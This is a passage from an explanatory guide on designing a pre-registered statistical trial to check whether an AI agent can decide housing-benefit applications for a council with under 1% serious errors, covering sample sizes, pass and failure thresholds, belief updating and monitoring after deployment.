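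Two judges examine every application, because rechecking only a sample of the judges' work would be too imprecise for a 1% standard. When a council tests its own claims, DWP's auditors repeat all the failures and a random 10% of the passes. In Eastmere that would mean repeating about 77 passes, and finding no missed errors in them would show only that fewer than about 3.8% of all passes contained one.

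The office will draw the last application by 30 September 2027, and the judges will publish their verdict by 31 December.

### Work out how many cases are enough

Twenty correct decisions out of twenty support, with 95% confidence, only a success rate above about 86%. This is a one-sided bound, meaning it limits only how low the success rate could be. The error rate could still be as high as about 14%, which would mean 840 serious errors a year in Eastmere.

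To show that the error rate is below *e* when the trial finds no errors, the number of cases *n* must satisfy:

(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

With *e* at 1%, *n* is 299. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut called the rule of three. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* operations, and *n* is over 30, the highest plausible risk is about 3 ÷ *n*. If a council audit found no errors in 40 claims, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 7%.

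Some statisticians use a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A University of York guide calculates the limit this way, and Eastmere would then need 368 cases. The city only needs to know that the rate is not too high, so the one-sided version suits it. But the officials should choose between the two before the trial, since the choice could decide the verdict.

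The 1% limit is a cautious upper bound on the agent's error rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later calculations can backfire. If 299 cases produced no errors, a finance officer who budgeted for a 1% rate would expect 60 serious errors a year. A Bayesian estimate that treats every error rate as equally likely beforehand gives about 20, and another standard starting assumption gives about 10. For a budget, an estimate with its starting assumption stated is better than the limit.

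These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Simpson and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed, and it got all 70 runs wrong. Ten runs on one application therefore can't replace runs on ten different applications.

### Trade false passes against false failures

A test with 299 cases and no errors allowed protects Eastmere from a bad agent but will often reject a good one. The table shows how often agents with different true error rates would pass.

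| Cases | Serious errors allowed | True rate 3% | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.01% | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 299 | 2 | 0.6% | 42% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 473 | 1 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 773 | 3 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 1,693 | 10 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 77% | Over 99% |

An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail the strictest test 78% of the time. If caseworkers make serious errors in 2% of decisions, that failure would harm tenants too, because the agent would have made about 30 serious errors a year, compared with the caseworkers' 120. Allowing two errors in 299 cases would pass this agent 81% of the time, but would also pass an agent at the 1% limit 42% of the time. Only a larger sample can reduce wrongful failures without increasing wrongful passes.

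Eastmere chooses 773 cases with at most three serious errors. For the extra sample of hard applications, it chooses 153 cases and again allows at most three errors, which would support a claim that the error rate on hard cases is below 5%. An agent that errs on 0.1% of all applications and 1% of hard ones would pass both tests about 92% of the time. Two judges would each spend an hour on each of the 926 applications, so the trial needs about 1,850 hours of judging, or roughly a year's work for one person. A city that can't afford this can run a smaller trial, but it should make a weaker claim.

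### Write down what each result will change

The director initially puts the probability that the agent's error rate is below 1% at 80%, and the head of appeals puts it at 20%. To work out how much the main sample's result should change these estimates, they compare a good agent, with an error rate of 0.3%, and a borderline one, with a rate of 1%. The good agent would pass 80% of the time and the borderline one 5%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 16.

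| Serious errors in 773 | Head of appeals, from 20% | Director, from 80% | What Eastmere does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 (pass) | 80% | 98% | Lets the agent decide without review for six months, if it also meets the other marks |
| 4–13 (unclear) | 5% | 47% | Keeps caseworkers in charge and runs one more trial |
| 14 or more (failure) | Near 0% | Near 0% | Rejects this version and publishes the errors |

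The agent fails if it makes 14 or more errors, because an agent with a 1% error rate would make that many less than 5% of the time. Within the unclear band, four errors would slightly favour the agent and 13 would count heavily against it, so the judges will publish the exact number. If the agent passes on the main sample but misses another mark, Eastmere also treats the result as unclear.

The repeat trial raises a borderline agent's probability of passing the main sample at some point from 5% to nearly 10%, because such an agent would land in the unclear band 92% of the time and get a second chance. But it also raises the probability for an agent with a 0.5% error rate from 46% to 71%. Eastmere accepts the added risk of passing a borderline agent but rules out a third trial, because enough repeats would eventually pass almost any agent that wasn't clearly bad.

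While the result remains unclear, staff could use the AI to flag possible mistakes for them to check. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of American food benefits, choosing cases for review by statistical risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as using the scores together with AI flags. The simulation assumed that 80% of the flags would be right, and Eastmere would have to test that assumption.

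Governments already attach consequences to error rates in advance. According to *Part 2 classification and recovery*, a British guide to housing-benefit overpayments, central government refunds all of the overpayments caused by a council's own errors if they stay below a lower threshold, but only 40% if they fall between the lower and upper thresholds. Audit Scotland reported that five councils could not claim a total of £784,000 in 2013/14 because they had exceeded the limits.

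But a sharp threshold can distort behaviour. From October 2027, American states with a food-benefit error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of the cost of the benefits. Chohlas-Wood reports that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme. Each state's error rate is estimated from a sample, so chance alone could put a state on either side of 6%. If results close to the threshold count as unclear, one error will less often have such large consequences.

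### Say who may amend the terms

Until the first application is drawn, the director and the head of appeals can change any term if both sign and publish the reason. After that, only the judges can make changes, and only before they learn which decisions came from the agent. For example, they could remove a duplicate application or correct a rule that Parliament had changed.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has rules for council audits that show how to amend terms openly. DWP listed its changes near the beginning of *Housing Benefit (subsidy) Assurance Process Module 6*, for the year to March 2025, and explained that it had reset sample sizes because there were fewer claims and the mix had changed. If a council and its auditor disagree about a case or the amount of testing, DWP decides.

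### Try to break the draft

Before the trial, each side writes down how likely it thinks each result is. The director gives a pass 60%, an unclear result 35% and a failure 5%. The head of appeals gives them 15%, 35% and 50%. The director's estimate for a pass is four times that of the head of appeals, and the director's estimate for a failure is a tenth of hers. If both had given a pass 90%, the trial would hardly be worth a year of judging, and they should look for a harder question they disagree on.

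Each of them also names the excuses they would be tempted to make if they lost, and they add a term to deal with each one.

| Tempting excuse | Term that answers it |
|---|---|
| Director: the supplier had too little time | The supplier confirms in writing that eight weeks is enough, or asks for more now |
| Director: the next model would have passed | It may have its own trial, but this result stands |
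| Head of appeals: the applications were too easy | She writes the list of hard types herself |
| Head of appeals: the judges missed errors | She gives them 20 extra files with planted traps, and they must catch at least 18 before the trial starts |

Finally, they check for cases the draft doesn't settle, since bettors have lost money over such gaps. They give the draft to a colleague who had no part in writing it and ask the colleague to rule on a few invented results. In one, the agent calculates the award correctly but gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. The colleague can't tell whether this counts as a serious error, so the writers add a line saying that it does.

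### A form to copy

| Part | Fill in | Eastmere's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | [System] can do [task] to [standard] in [setting] | The agent decides all new applications with under 1% serious errors |
| Cases | [Number] drawn at random from [source], plus [number] hard ones | 773 new applications, plus 153 hard ones |
| Human baseline | [People] on the same cases | Eastmere's caseworkers |
| System | [Version, tools, attempts, human help, cost, preparation] | Frozen version, one attempt, £12 limit, eight weeks |
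| Judges and date | [Names], without knowing who did the work, by [date] | Three outside assessors, 31 December 2027 |
| Pass, unclear, failure | [Results for each] | 0–3, 4–13, 14 or more; at most three errors on hard cases; no more than the caseworkers |
| Beliefs | From [%] to [%] for each result | 20% to 80%, 5% or near 0% for the sceptic |
| Actions | [What each result leads to] | Six months' use, one repeat, or rejection |
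| Changes | [Who], until [when] | Both sides until the first draw, then the judges |
| Predictions and excuses | [Each side's, with dates] | Published before the first draw |

A forecaster with no budget can rely on someone else's trial. She needs only a few sentences:

*I give a __% chance that by [date], [source] will report [result]. If the report is unclear, [person] will decide. I now give the wider claim a __% chance. I will change this to __% if the answer is yes and __% if it is no.*

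She might give a 15% chance that, by the end of 2028, a British council will publish a trial like Eastmere's in which an agent passes. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to the wider claim that an agent could do the job, and would raise this to 80% if such a result is published. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 21% if none is (0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 21% ≈ 30%). The lack of a published pass should change her estimate only slightly because councils may not have run such a trial.

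She can also spend a weekend trying an agent on 20 realistic applications written by a friend who knows the rules. A test this small can refute a claim of very high reliability much more easily than it can support one. Twenty correct answers would be far from showing that the rate of serious errors is below 1%, but three serious errors would be strong evidence against that claim, since an agent with a 1% rate would make three or more in only about one in a thousand such tests.

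### When the result stops applying

The mix of applications can change after the trial. Pensioners' share of housing-benefit spending rose from 44% to 55% in one year, according to DWP, as working-age claimants moved to another benefit, Universal Credit. Suppose the agent makes serious errors in 0.3% of simple cases and 2% of complicated ones. If the share of complicated cases rises from 20% to 50%, its overall error rate rises from 0.64% to 1.15%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Eastmere should record error rates by type of case so that it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes.

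Applicants' own use of AI could also change the mix of forms. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly reports that benefit appeals to DWP have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. This doesn't show that the tools caused the rise, but an agent tested on forms that people filled in themselves may face more forms filled in with AI a year later.

Model updates are harder to notice. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score on 58 insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with no change in the model's name or the test. The improvement amounts to only two cases, but an unannounced change could also make a system worse. Eastmere's contract should require the supplier to keep the tested version running, and any replacement should go through a new trial.

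After a pass, staff should check a random 60 decisions a month. If the error rate rose to 3%, a month's sample would contain at least one serious error 84% of the time. But an agent still at 0.3% would also have a serious error in its sample about one month in six, so after a single error staff should check 60 more decisions, and return to full review if they find another. If the errors all come from one kind of application, Eastmere could return that kind to caseworkers and test the narrower claim about the rest. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be easier to use safely than a stronger one whose failures are unpredictable.

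Some tasks have no agreed right answer. *Street-Level AI* (2025) asked language models which homeless households should get help first. Some models favoured the most vulnerable households and others those likely to benefit most, and their answers were inconsistent when they had no explicit information about risk. Three judges could likewise disagree without any of them being wrong. A city could measure how consistent an agent is, or how often it agrees with experienced staff, but it can't measure an error rate until its elected leaders have decided whom the service should put first.
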